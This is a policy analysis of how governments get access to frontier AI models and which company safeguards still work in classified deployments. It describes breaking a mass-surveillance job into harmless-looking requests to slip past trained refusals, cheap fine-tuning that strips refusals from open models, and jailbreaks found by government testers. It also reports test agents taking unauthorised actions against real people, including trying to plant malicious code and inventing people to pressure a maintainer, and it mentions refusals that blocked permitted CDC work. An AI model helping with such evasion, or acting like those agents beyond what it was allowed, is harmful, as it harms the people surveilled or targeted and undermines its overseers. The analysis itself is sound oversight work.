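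The act also has a less familiar power, the national security notice, which can require an operator in the United Kingdom to provide services that help an intelligence agency work "more securely or more effectively". Read literally, that could include access to an AI model. A commissioner must approve these notices too, their main purpose cannot be something that needs a warrant, and the government must pay part of the company's costs. Nobody has publicly reported such a notice to an AI company, but recipients must keep notices secret, so the lack of reports is weak evidence that none exists.

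### Apple's encrypted storage

Apple's Advanced Data Protection setting keeps the encryption keys for most of a user's iCloud storage on the user's own devices, so Apple cannot read that data even if it receives a valid warrant. In January 2025 the Home Office gave Apple a technical capability notice, which the Washington Post reported the following month. According to Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge*, the reported demand covered data that Apple users anywhere in the world had stored on iCloud.

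According to Computer Weekly, a court document supports this worldwide scope and indicates that the notice covered all iCloud data, not just data protected by the optional setting. But the document rests on "assumed facts", which let judges hear legal arguments without making the government confirm a secret, so it does not prove what the notice required.

Apple stopped offering the setting to new British users in February 2025 and challenged the notice at the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance. The government argued that even the existence of the case should be secret. The tribunal rejected this in April 2025.

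The Trump administration also objected. On 19 August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for access to Americans' encrypted data. On 1 October the Financial Times reported that the Home Office had issued a new order in September, this time aimed at British users. The tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim because circumstances had changed, and Apple brought a second in July 2026. As far as the public can tell, pressure from the US government did more to narrow the demand than the reviews the act provides.

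On 19 November 2026, the tribunal confirmed that the government had given Apple a notice. The government's policy was to "neither confirm nor deny" such orders, but the judges inferred that it had authorised officials to brief newspapers about this one, as Crane (2026) explains in *Julian Milford KC, Christopher Knight KC and Raphael Hogarth in Apple case*. It had also let Apple brief members of the Trump administration. Two members of Congress wrote in a letter, quoted by the judges Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), that the British government allowed Apple to talk to the vice president and the attorney general but forbade it to discuss the details with Congress.

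The hearing behind this decision had three parts, the first of which was open to the public. For the second, the tribunal excluded the campaign groups that had brought a related case, and for the third it excluded Apple as well. A barrister appointed by the tribunal argued for the excluded parties. This process gives a secret notice more independent scrutiny than a classified contract gets, but Apple could not hear everything the government said about an order Apple must obey.

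The tribunal has not decided whether the notice is lawful, and its content remains secret. The parties expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027. Apple's challenge has five grounds, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules*. One concerns whether the power extends to interception outside Britain, and another concerns whether the government may use it to regulate the security a company offers its customers. The second question matters to any AI company that wants to encrypt chats so that it cannot read them.

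*UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026) reports that British users who had not already turned the setting on still could not do so on 21 November. Those who already had it on will have to turn it off to keep using their accounts, but Apple had not set a deadline. If the Financial Times has the date right, the second notice will lapse in September 2027 unless the minister renews or extends it.

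The government's defence resembles Secretary Hegseth's argument that no supplier should have a veto. A spokesperson quoted in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) said decisions about public safety should be made by elected governments and independent judges, "not in the boardrooms of technology companies". A warrant is useless if only the suspect can read the data, but Apple says it has never built a backdoor or master key and never will. A key that Apple kept for British warrants could attract thieves and other governments. Unlike Hegseth, the Home Office needed a judicial commissioner's approval to act.

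### British memoranda with AI companies

Britain gets access to AI models through published memoranda that are voluntary and not legally binding. Its Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) signed one with each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in 2025.

The earliest of these agreements, DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), is mainly about using AI to improve public services. Anthropic and the AI Security Institute also agreed to continue their joint research on AI's capabilities and risks. The government may draw on Anthropic's Economic Index, which describes how people use its models across the economy. That data is far less intrusive than a person's chats.

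DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) goes further towards state use. It mentions possible projects in "justice, defence and security" and a possible programme for sharing technical information with the institute. Most of the commitments are things the two sides "may" do or explore.

Google DeepMind made the firmest promise about models. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) says the company will give the institute "priority technical access" to its frontier models. The memorandum lasts 36 months. It also gives British scientists priority access to research tools such as AlphaGenome, and the two sides will explore a version of Gemini for government departments. The government promises little in return beyond cooperation. It makes no financial commitment and says that taking part will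 neither help nor harm Google when it competes for contracts.

None of the three memoranda specifies when the institute gets a model, how long it may keep the model or what officials may do with it apart from research and testing. The access is therefore fully informal, although the memoranda do better on publication than the American testing framework. A company can also legally refuse access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute cannot compel companies to share models and depends on their goodwill.

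Britain's access also depends on the US government's goodwill. In October 2026, the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the British institute unreleased models, and had then reversed its position. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) describes the reversal as a softer stance on international safety work. Google DeepMind is based in London but has an American owner, so it might not have kept its promise of priority access if the request had been firmer.

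### Australia's three levels

Australia's Assistance and Access Act of 2018 lets agencies start with a voluntary request and move up to an order. It covers anyone who provides an electronic service with at least one user in Australia, so it almost certainly includes AI companies.

Suppose the Australian police are investigating a suspect who uses a chatbot. They could ask for help at three levels:

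- With a technical assistance request, they ask the company to explain how it stores deleted chats. The company may refuse.
- With a technical assistance notice, they require the company to help with a tool it already has, such as one for exporting an account's files. The company must comply if it can.
- With a technical capability notice, the attorney-general requires the company to build something new, such as a tool that copies the suspect's future chats as they arrive. The communications minister must approve the notice.

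The police would still need a warrant to read the chats. Under the act as Parliament passed it, a company that disobeyed a compulsory notice could be fined about A$10 million. Staff who reveal a request or notice without permission can go to prison for up to five years, even if the request was voluntary.

A company that agrees to a voluntary request gets legal protection for the help it gives, which may make refusing less attractive. The company also knows that the agency can often follow a refusal with a compulsory notice. But refusal remains a real option, because the law imposes no penalty for it and some requests have no compulsory equivalent. Australia's foreign intelligence service, for instance, can make requests but cannot issue notices.

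No judge has to approve any of the three. A company facing a capability notice can first ask for an assessment by a technical expert and a retired judge, but the attorney-general only has to consider their report. In 2020 James Renwick, then the independent monitor of Australia's security laws, recommended that an independent body approve the compulsory notices.

Australia's requirements for independent approval are weaker than Britain's, but its law more clearly limits what the government can demand. Agencies may not make a company build a "systemic weakness", meaning one that affects a whole class of technology. Under the act, this includes a new ability to decrypt protected data, so an order like Britain's to Apple would probably be unlawful in Australia. The same limit might protect an AI company from having to weaken its safeguards for all users, though the drafters were thinking of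 encryption.

Australia has also signed a memorandum with Anthropic, dated 1 April 2026. The Australian Government (2026) describes it as a statement of intent with no legal effect. It provides for technical exchanges with Australia's AI Safety Institute on capabilities and risks, including risks to national security, but does not promise the institute early access to models.

### China's intelligence law

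China's *PRC National Intelligence Law* (2017) has the broadest wording of the three assistance laws. In an English translation, Article 7 requires every organisation and citizen to "support, assist and cooperate with the state intelligence work in accordance with the law". Article 14 lets intelligence agencies ask organisations and citizens for the help they need, though the Chinese verb, *yaoqiu*, can mean either "request" or "demand".

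Lawyers and governments disagree about how much the law obliges a company to do. Huawei's Chinese lawyers told US regulators in 2018 that the law did not authorise the government to make the company put backdoors in its equipment. The text partly supports them, since the duty applies only "in accordance with the law" and another article requires agencies to respect people's rights. In 2019 Premier Li Keqiang also denied that China asks its companies to spy on other countries.

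The opposing view is that refusing to help is risky. WITA's *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, a reprint of a Lawfare article, notes that the authorities may detain or prosecute people who "obstruct" intelligence work, and that the law doesn't distinguish obstruction from failing to help. The law also defines intelligence work broadly enough to include protecting economic prosperity. A company that relied on the phrase "in accordance with the law" would need a court willing to rule against the security services, and Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party.

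The exact wording of China's intelligence law may matter less than either side assumes. The Government of Canada's *China’s intelligence law and the country’s future intelligence competitions* argues that the law partly codified existing practice. If so, Chinese agencies could probably get a company's help without the law. The law shows that a company has little protection if it refuses, but it does not show that any particular AI company has received a request.

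### Chinese military use of commercial models

The Chinese military can also buy AI, and much of the public evidence comes from its procurement notices. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, found dozens of documents over six months in which buyers explicitly asked for tools based on DeepSeek's models. The foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* cautions that notices for military AI are a small share of the roughly 25,000 that the procurement platform posts daily.

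Other researchers found similar requests, so the demand for commercial models is well documented. In a report in BusinessWorld, Reuters counted a dozen military tenders that indicated the use of DeepSeek, but it could not verify all of those Jamestown had seen. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reviewed three years of notices, and its paper *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* lists requests to deploy models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and iFlytek, among others.

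*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines thousands of requests from 2023 and 2024, but as its title suggests, a request only records what a buyer wants. Contract awards are better evidence. CSET analysed 338 suppliers that had won AI-related military contracts and found that nearly three-quarters reported no state ownership. These companies won 764 contracts, more than state-owned firms or research institutions did. The figures cover many kinds of AI, so they do not show how many contracts involved language models.

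Evidence of actual use is much thinner. Reuters reviewed hundreds of papers, patents and procurement records but could not establish whether all the products they described had been built. *Artificial Eyes*, Recorded Future's study of generative AI in Chinese military intelligence, warns that its sources may not represent official policy. These records make it likely that some units use commercial models, but they cannot show how widely or how well.

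The procurement notices cannot show whether DeepSeek itself helps the military, because the company publishes its weights and a contractor can use them without its knowledge, as Chinese researchers did with Meta's Llama. A US official told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek had willingly helped the military, but the government did not publish its evidence, and DeepSeek did not answer Reuters' later questions. DeepSeek's early licence prohibited military use, but the licence for its R1 model, released in January 2025, did not.

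A developer's ability to refuse the state has little practical effect on access to open models like DeepSeek's. A Chinese developer that wanted to refuse access to a closed model would have to risk a public dispute with the state, and no Chinese AI company is known to have had one like Anthropic's.

### France and Mistral

France has chosen Paris-based Mistral AI as its favoured national supplier. In March 2025 the French Ministry of the Armed Forces announced that its AI agency, AMIAD, had signed a cooperation agreement with Mistral. A three-year framework agreement followed on 16 December, according to Army Recognition's *France deploys Mistral AI across military to accelerate operational decision making*. A framework agreement sets terms for orders a government may place later, so it does not show how much the military uses the models.

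The French armed forces ministry's framework agreement with Mistral AI covers the company's models, software and services. The Star's *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* (2026) lists users beyond the armed forces, including the Atomic Energy Commission, the national aerospace research office and the navy's hydrographic service. AMIAD, which oversees the arrangement, can keep these bodies from negotiating separately, but it is not an independent check because it belongs to the same ministry as the users.

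A national supplier solves one of the Pentagon's worries about Anthropic, and a foreign government can't easily switch the models off. France also has fewer alternatives if Mistral objects to a use, so in theory Mistral has more bargaining power than an American developer. In practice, a defence ministry is a prestigious customer for a company that markets itself as Europe's answer to American AI. Mistral has shown no reluctance to do defence work, and in February 2025 it announced a partnership with Helsing, a German maker of military drones and software.

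If Mistral did refuse, EU law would not help it much, because the AI Act excludes purely military uses. A European lab would be relying on its contract, with no regulator to appeal to (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). The French state also has a stronger option under a 2023 law, which lets the cabinet requisition goods and services by decree when it finds a serious threat to the country.

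### States that depend on foreign suppliers

Most countries have no frontier developer of their own, so another country's government can interrupt their access. In early June 2026, according to The Wire, India had just joined a small group of countries with access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. On 12 June the US export-control letter led Anthropic to switch off two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Indian developers lost both overnight. Other Anthropic models still worked, so India may have kept access to the preview.

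Americans also lost the models, and the suspension did not target India. But an American customer could complain to a member of Congress or challenge the government in an American court. Outlook Business' *Anthropic Suspends Fable 5, Mythos 5 AI Models Globally* predicted that the suspension would affect Indian companies. These companies had no comparable way to object, and neither India's government nor its courts had any part in the decision.

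The next such order could be worse for foreigners. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI companies to consider whether they need controls to check their users' nationality. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality reliably in June, it could have cut off Indians while keeping the models available to Americans. Anthropic would have lost less revenue, and fewer Americans would have had a reason to demand the models' return.

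The supplier itself can also end access, as Microsoft did in 2025 when it cut off some cloud services to an Israeli military unit. A government can protect itself by buying from several companies, but this helps less if the US government has authority over all of them. Open-weight models avoid this problem, but many of the strongest come from China. India has a border dispute with China, so Indian agencies would have to test these models carefully for hidden behaviour. They would also need computing power to run them.

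## Which company safeguards still work when the state is the user?

Most of the protections around an AI model work only if the company can see how customers use it or can change it quickly. In a classified deployment, the company can usually do neither. It is left with a contract whose compliance it cannot check and the refusals it trained into the model. Government customers can often get a version that refuses less.

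### Claude Gov on a classified network

Anthropic's lawsuits made public how its government variant is set up technically. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025) introduced the models in June 2025, when agencies were already using them. Anthropic had built them from those agencies' feedback and limited access to people who work in classified environments. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) lists intelligence analysis and simulation among their uses. Judge Lin noted in March, in the *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, that Claude Gov can also analyse documents marked "Top Secret". Caution with such documents is reasonable in a public model, because the user may have stolen them.

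Anthropic can enforce its usage policy only if it learns of a breach. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the company cannot view the Department of War's prompts, so it would have to hear about a breach from the department, a contractor or a leak. The policy may still influence officials who want to keep their promises, and a contractor's lawyers may stop a project that would break it. The department spent about three months trying to remove the last two limits, which suggests it expected them to matter. But Secretary Hegseth also objected on principle to any supplier having a veto, so he might have fought just as hard over limits that had no practical effect.

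Blocking software has to sit between the user and the model, and someone has to keep it running. On the public version of Claude, this software can intervene during a conversation. Claude Gov has only its limited monitor, which cannot stop a request or change the model's behaviour.

Such software can fail even on systems the company controls. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on contractors' chats from May 2025 until April 2026. Anthropic disclosed the gap in August. A company would have no way to discover a similar gap on a classified network.

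Monitoring is useful only if someone reads the results. The department could use the monitor's risk scores to catch misuse by its own staff, or give the scores to its inspector general. The public does not know whether anyone at the department reads them.

Anthropic also can no longer fix weaknesses quickly. OpenAI fixed the flaws that testers found in ChatGPT Agent in one business day. Anthropic can fix an installed copy of Claude Gov only by training a replacement, which the department and its cloud providers then have to test. Until then, any jailbreak that works on the old model will keep working unless the department blocks it itself.

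The department's own tests, which Anthropic neither runs nor supervises, make up for part of this loss. Testers give each new model prompts that imitate real tasks, then compare its answers with baseline results and with what people would say. The tests can catch a model that invents facts or misreads an order, which protects soldiers and civilians. They are probably worse at catching a model that is too willing to help, because the testers work for the customer.

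### Refusals inside the model

Trained refusals are part of the weights, so they work without a network connection and without the company watching. The D.C. Circuit's majority described two kinds. Anthropic has blocked Claude from performing specific tasks, such as making biological or nuclear weapons. It also trains Claude to follow general principles, which, according to its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, include respect for "individual privacy and political freedom". This second kind of training might make Claude hesitate over a surveillance task that isn't on any list of forbidden topics.

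The appeals court wrote that such restrictions had stopped Claude from doing what government users asked "on more than one occasion". The best-documented case is from 2025, when Claude refused requests at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Lin found no sign that the CDC suspected malice or negligence, or that it was unhappy with how Anthropic solved the problem. During the later contract negotiations, Anthropic told the department that the issue was "now almost resolved".

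The government still used the incident against Anthropic. At a July hearing in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, the government's lawyer James Harlow argued that a guardrail had stopped the CDC from using Claude for something it was allowed to do. He said the department feared the same thing would happen when lives were at risk. Lin replied that the CDC had been using the commercial model (Parloff, 2026).

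Lin was right that the incident reveals little about Claude Gov, which Anthropic built for different users, and Harlow was right that a trained refusal can stop a government agency with a legitimate purpose. But Anthropic worked promptly to solve the problem, which was good for an agency whose staff need to ask about dangerous diseases. The incident also shows that a refusal may be only the start of a negotiation in which a large customer has considerable influence.

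A refusal also depends on what the model can tell from the prompt. Claude cannot check whether an official has a warrant, whether a list of names came from a court or a data broker, or whether the people on it are American, so it has to take much of the official's explanation on trust. If it refuses, the official can try different wording. Repeated attempts on a public product may get the account banned, but Anthropic never sees attempts made on a classified network, and the model there does not learn from them.

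Training is the safeguard that holds up best in a classified deployment, but the D.C. Circuit's ruling gives developers a reason to weaken it. The majority accepted Anthropic's control over training as part of the case for excluding the company, so a developer that wants military customers may prefer to train refusals out of the government version of its model.

The department's complaint about surprises is reasonable. Harlow told Lin that with each new model, officials have to ask whether the company has slipped in another guardrail. A company could reduce this problem by telling the department in advance what a model will refuse, but it could not list everything, because a model trained on general principles may refuse something nobody thought to test.

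### One request, three routes

Suppose an official wants a profile of each of the one million residents of an American city. The official has a file on each resident, with property records, social media posts and phone locations bought from a broker. Each profile should cover the person's religion, health, friends and politics, and score how likely they are to join a protest.

The official, the city and the prices here are invented. If each file has 3,000 words and each profile 400, the model has to read about 4 billion tokens and write about 530 million. Tokens are the word fragments companies charge by. At $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, profiling the whole city would cost about $20,000.

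The official first tries an ordinary business account and explains the whole plan, and the model probably refuses. The official then sends one file at a time and asks for a short summary for a caseworker, ending with a number for "likelihood of attending public events". The model probably complies, because caseworkers do need summaries and no single file shows that there are 999,999 others. Filters for weapons or cyberattacks won't flag these requests, because they involve neither.

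But a million files in the same format stand out to anyone who looks at the account as a whole. The company can notice the pattern and close the account, though it might miss the pattern, especially if the customer has negotiated a contract that limits how long the company keeps prompts to a brief period.

The official then sends the same files to a government variant like Claude Gov. The job breaches a usage policy that forbids mass surveillance of Americans, but the company can't know that. The monitor may give some prompts a high score, but it can't stop them. A supervisor or inspector general could intervene, though both work for the same government as the official. If the contract instead allows any lawful use, government lawyers may decide there is no breach because the agency bought the location data.

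The third route is to download an open-weight model and remove its refusals. In 2023, Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish used further training to undo most refusals in Meta's Llama 2 chat models, on a single graphics processor and for less than $200. The official's technicians need more computing power than that to process a million files. The model may also be weaker than the best closed ones, but summarising files is not a demanding task. The licence may forbid surveillance, but the developer will probably never learn how the model is being used.

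| Protection | Public product | Government variant like Claude Gov | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | Company can enforce it | Company cannot check it | At most a licence |
| Trained refusals | Probably stop the open request, but not the divided one | The same, or weaker | Removable |
| Blocking software | Runs, but may not recognise the task | None | Only if the agency installs it |
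| Monitoring | Company can see the pattern | Company cannot see the scores | Only the agency's own |
| Cutting off access | Possible at any time | Impossible once installed | Impossible |

Trained refusals work best against a single, obviously dangerous request, such as one for a nerve agent recipe. Mass surveillance consists of many requests that look harmless one at a time. The best protection against it is monitoring across a whole account, which Anthropic gives up in a classified deployment.

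### OpenAI's cloud arrangement

OpenAI claims that its cloud-only agreement with the Department of War keeps this protection. It says it does not give the department a model with the guardrails off and can verify for itself that nobody crosses its red lines.

OpenAI has an advantage because it runs the model and every prompt has to pass through its system. Its classifiers could detect a million similar files and block them without anyone retraining the model. The invented request would also breach the surveillance wording OpenAI added in March, which covers personal data bought from brokers. For this request, OpenAI's protections look stronger than Anthropic's, since OpenAI may be able to detect and stop the breach.

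A classifier can screen only what reaches the model. It can't detect whether an agency bought a set of phone locations or collected them abroad, or what happens after the model answers. An agency could use the same prompt to have a model label an object in a picture as an enemy vehicle, whether an officer then spends ten minutes checking the label or a weapon fires on the object automatically.

OpenAI's cleared engineers could fill some of these gaps by asking where the data came from and who checks the answers. But they can ask only about projects they know of, and secrecy rules prevent them from discussing a suspected breach with most of their colleagues or the press. They could report it to an inspector general or the congressional intelligence committees, but this can be awkward because their usual job is to help the customer they would be reporting. The public does not know how many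 of these engineers there are or what they are allowed to see.

If the department treated a blocked prompt as a breach of President Trump's June rule against supplier interference, OpenAI might have to choose between enforcing its limits and keeping its contract.

In an internal memo of 27 February that later leaked, Amodei called the "safety layer" in OpenAI's arrangement "safety theater", according to a news article in the court record. He had just lost the department's business to OpenAI, and he later apologised for the memo's tone. His criticism is fair if the software misses most misuse or nobody acts on its warnings, but there is no public evidence of either. OpenAI could answer the criticism by letting an outsider with a security clearance examine the logs and publish how often the software has blocked a government request.

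### Microsoft's withdrawal from an Israeli intelligence unit

A company that runs a government's cloud services may not know how the government uses them. In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's electronic spying unit, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls from Gaza and the West Bank. Much of the data was in the Netherlands. Microsoft's terms prohibit using its services for mass surveillance of civilians.

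Microsoft had reviewed its work for the Israeli military a few months earlier, and said in May 2025 that it had found no evidence that the military had broken the company's terms or used its technology to harm people in Gaza. Microsoft also acknowledged that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers.

After the August report, Microsoft hired a law firm for a second review. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting, and that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Microsoft said it had not looked at the ministry's data, in keeping with its privacy promises to customers. The reviewers relied instead on the company's business records, such as accounts and internal messages.

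Microsoft's withdrawal shows that a company can enforce its terms against a military customer, at least for services it runs itself. But the unit had already used the system for years. The Guardian reported that the unit moved its data out of the Netherlands within days of the first article, weeks before Microsoft acted, and planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. The withdrawal may have caused the unit expense and delay, but it probably did not end the surveillance.

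OpenAI should be able to notice more than Microsoft did, because its classifiers scan prompts automatically, while Microsoft was mainly renting out storage it had promised not to inspect. But the Microsoft case is also a reason to be cautious about relying on a company's own staff. According to the Guardian, some executives worried that employees in Israel had not told them everything they knew about the unit's work. Engineers who work closely with a military customer may come to share its goals or not want to cause trouble.

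### Project Nimbus

Israel's government also buys cloud services from Google and Amazon under Project Nimbus, a 2021 contract worth about $1.2 billion. In October 2025 the Guardian and the same two partners reported that the contract bars the companies from suspending or restricting Israel's access, even if Israel breaks their terms of service. The full contract is not public, and the report relied on leaked documents and people who knew about the negotiations.

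Google has said that the Israeli ministries using its commercial cloud agree to follow its terms of service and acceptable-use policy, and that the work is not aimed at sensitive, classified or military tasks relevant to weapons or intelligence. This account and the leaked terms can both be correct, because a ministry can promise to follow a policy in a contract that prevents the company from cutting it off for breaking that promise. Google might still be able to complain or go to court, but it would have given up the power to cut off service, which Microsoft used.

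Under the reported contract, if a foreign court ordered one of the companies to hand over Israeli data and keep the order secret, the company was also supposed to alert Israel with a coded payment whose amount indicated the country. Both companies denied evading their legal obligations. If the report is right, Israel had negotiated a way to learn about other governments' access to its data, while the companies had given up most of their power over what Israel did with it.

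A government has good reasons to want protection against a shutdown. If its hospitals and tax offices depend on a foreign company's servers, a boycott campaign or a change of management abroad could disrupt services for millions of people. Israel reportedly wanted the restriction because it expected employees, shareholders or activists to pressure the companies. A narrower contract term could limit that risk by requiring a notice period or exempting essential civilian services from suspension. A ban on any suspension also protects an intelligence unit that uses the service for mass surveillance.

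### Do safety frameworks cover government variants?

Safety frameworks are mainly about catastrophes. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) concentrates on three dangers, which *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* lists as misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, AI that automates AI research, and the production of chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025 version) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Profiling a million residents would not normally count as severe harm. A company can reasonably leave surveillance to its usage policy, but it may have no way to enforce that policy on a classified network.

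Frameworks are more useful for catastrophic risks from a government variant, though only some of a company's tests of the public model apply to the variant. Tests of what the model can do probably carry over, because a variant built from the same model should have similar abilities. Tests of safeguards don't carry over, because even if red-teamers (people hired to attack a model's defences) can't get weapons advice past the public model's filters, a variant without those filters may still give it.

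Anthropic said in June 2025 that Claude Gov had undergone the same safety testing as all its other models. That is reassuring about the model's abilities and general behaviour. Developers usually publish the details of their tests in a system card, a document released with a model, but Anthropic is not known to have published one for Claude Gov. Outsiders therefore cannot compare Claude Gov's refusals with those of the public version.

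The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy allowed the company to give "trusted users" a model with reduced safeguards if other controls, such as vetting, monitoring and logging, provided equal assurance. A soldier with a top-secret clearance has been through more vetting than almost any other customer. But monitoring and logs are harder to count as assurance for Anthropic if only the department can read them.

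Anthropic has since made the policy more flexible. The AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin criticises its third version for dropping the company's promise to slow down or stop on its own if it cannot show that the risks are under control. He also objects to a separate "frontier compliance framework", which has no binding rules on how the company uses its models internally. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei defends both changes as necessary for flexibility. A company that wants more freedom over its own use of a model is unlikely to bind itself to strict rules about a government's use.

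The August risk report's discussion of misalignment focuses mostly on Anthropic's own use of its models. Its long appendix on monitoring describes how the company watches and blocks models inside its own systems. The report argues that catastrophic harm from outside use is less likely than from internal use, and only "somewhat likely to be mitigated" if a model were misaligned. The headings in the misalignment discussion do not mention Claude Gov or government customers, although the text may discuss government use elsewhere. Models other than the two most capable get about a page.

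In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that section for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause one. They had less confidence in Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

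This reasoning applies to Claude Gov better than an argument based on safeguards, because a government variant has roughly the same limits on its abilities as the standard model. But it is less reassuring as models improve, and a military can connect a model to systems where even a modest failure could kill people.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as "relatively lightweight" and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

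In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team the kind of access that Anthropic employees have, according to the company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic wants outside evaluators to know as much about its systems as it does, and METR will publish the results of its assessments. The access should produce better evidence about how Anthropic trains its models, possibly including the government variants. But it cannot show METR how the department uses them, because Anthropic's own employees don't know either. To learn that, METR would need the department's permission and staff with security clearances.

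## Does state access make AI safer or more dangerous?

Companies lose much of their control over a model once a state runs it on government networks. That loss may be worth accepting if government agencies find dangers the companies would miss. But states also use models for work in which a mistake can kill people, and a model that obeys every order could help a ruler who wants to break the law.

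### Tests that changed a product

The argument for government testers is that they have classified knowledge companies lack, such as which details would help someone build a nuclear weapon. A company that has to guess will block harmless physics questions and may miss dangerous ones. Anthropic therefore worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the US nuclear stockpile, on a classifier that detects attempts to misuse Claude for nuclear weapons. The company reports in *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* that it already runs the classifier on Claude's traffic, that early results look good, and that it will share the approach with other developers through an industry body. Outsiders have to take much of this on trust, because they would need the classified knowledge to check whether the classifier blocks the right questions.

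From May 2025 until the release of GPT-5 that August, the UK AI Security Institute attacked OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse to test them. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) mentions more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. Some were about settings that let harmful material in or out without triggering the filters, and OpenAI corrected those settings. By the end, the institute's testers needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal attack, and they set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker. Findings by US and British testers also led Anthropic to change the design of its filters, according to the law firm Burges Salmon.

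Most of this evidence comes from companies that want the cooperation to look successful, but they describe specific faults and repairs. The benefit depends on when the testing happens and whether someone checks the repair. British testers took about six hours to find a method that defeated GPT-5.5's guardrails on every malicious prompt they had prepared. OpenAI issued a patch, but a configuration problem kept the testers from confirming that it worked, according to Digital Today. In September 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5.1 to selected US organisations without letting the British institute test it first. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* notes that a later review can still find problems, but too late for the company to fix them before launch.

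### What the government changed in Fable 5

The clearest case of a government forcing a change is Fable 5, which Anthropic took offline in June after the export-control letter. Amazon researchers had found a way to prompt the model to identify software vulnerabilities its safeguards should have kept it from discussing. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

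Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards. The new classifier interrupts more harmless coding work than the old safeguards did.

It is doubtful that the shutdown made anyone much safer. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that recalling models over such narrow findings would halt almost all new releases by frontier developers. Anthropic had an obvious interest in calling the flaw minor, and officials who learn of one flaw in the safeguards of a powerful hacking tool may reasonably worry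 about others. But the government has not published its evidence. It would have made a stronger case for the shutdown if it could show that its concern was serious, especially as the shutdown also took the model away from people using it to secure their software.

The more lasting result may be greater state access. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to models and their safeguards, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company had also agreed to collaborate on future releases and report malicious activity, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. Bove (2026) calls the outcome a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

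### Theft and early repair

Agencies might also protect models from foreign spies. An intelligence service can detect preparations for a theft that a company's security team would miss, and a warning may let the company move or lock down the weights in time. Vinh Nguyen, the former NSA official, writes for the Council on Foreign Relations that the June memorandum pairs contracts with shared threat intelligence and joint work against distillation. In distillation, a rival trains its model on another model's answers. Anthropic has accused the Chinese company Alibaba of using almost 29 million exchanges with Claude to extract its abilities.

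Distillation needs only a model's answers, so guarding the weights won't stop it. State access can also make theft easier by putting the weights on more networks and within reach of more people. Agencies lose secrets too, as the NSA did with EternalBlue. No agency is publicly known to have stopped a theft of frontier weights, though a successful operation would probably stay secret.

Early access to a model that finds software flaws helps trusted partners, such as power companies, only if they can fix the flaws before attackers have a similar model. The Arms Control Association reports that experts expected other companies, including Chinese ones, to have models with such abilities soon. A month's head start may be enough to patch a web browser but not to replace a power station's control systems.

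### An accident during a test

Government testing can itself be dangerous. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute gave AI agents a hacking exercise on simulated networks, with open internet access and the developers' cyber filters switched off. It ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes ten runs in which agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, an agent tried to put malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm.

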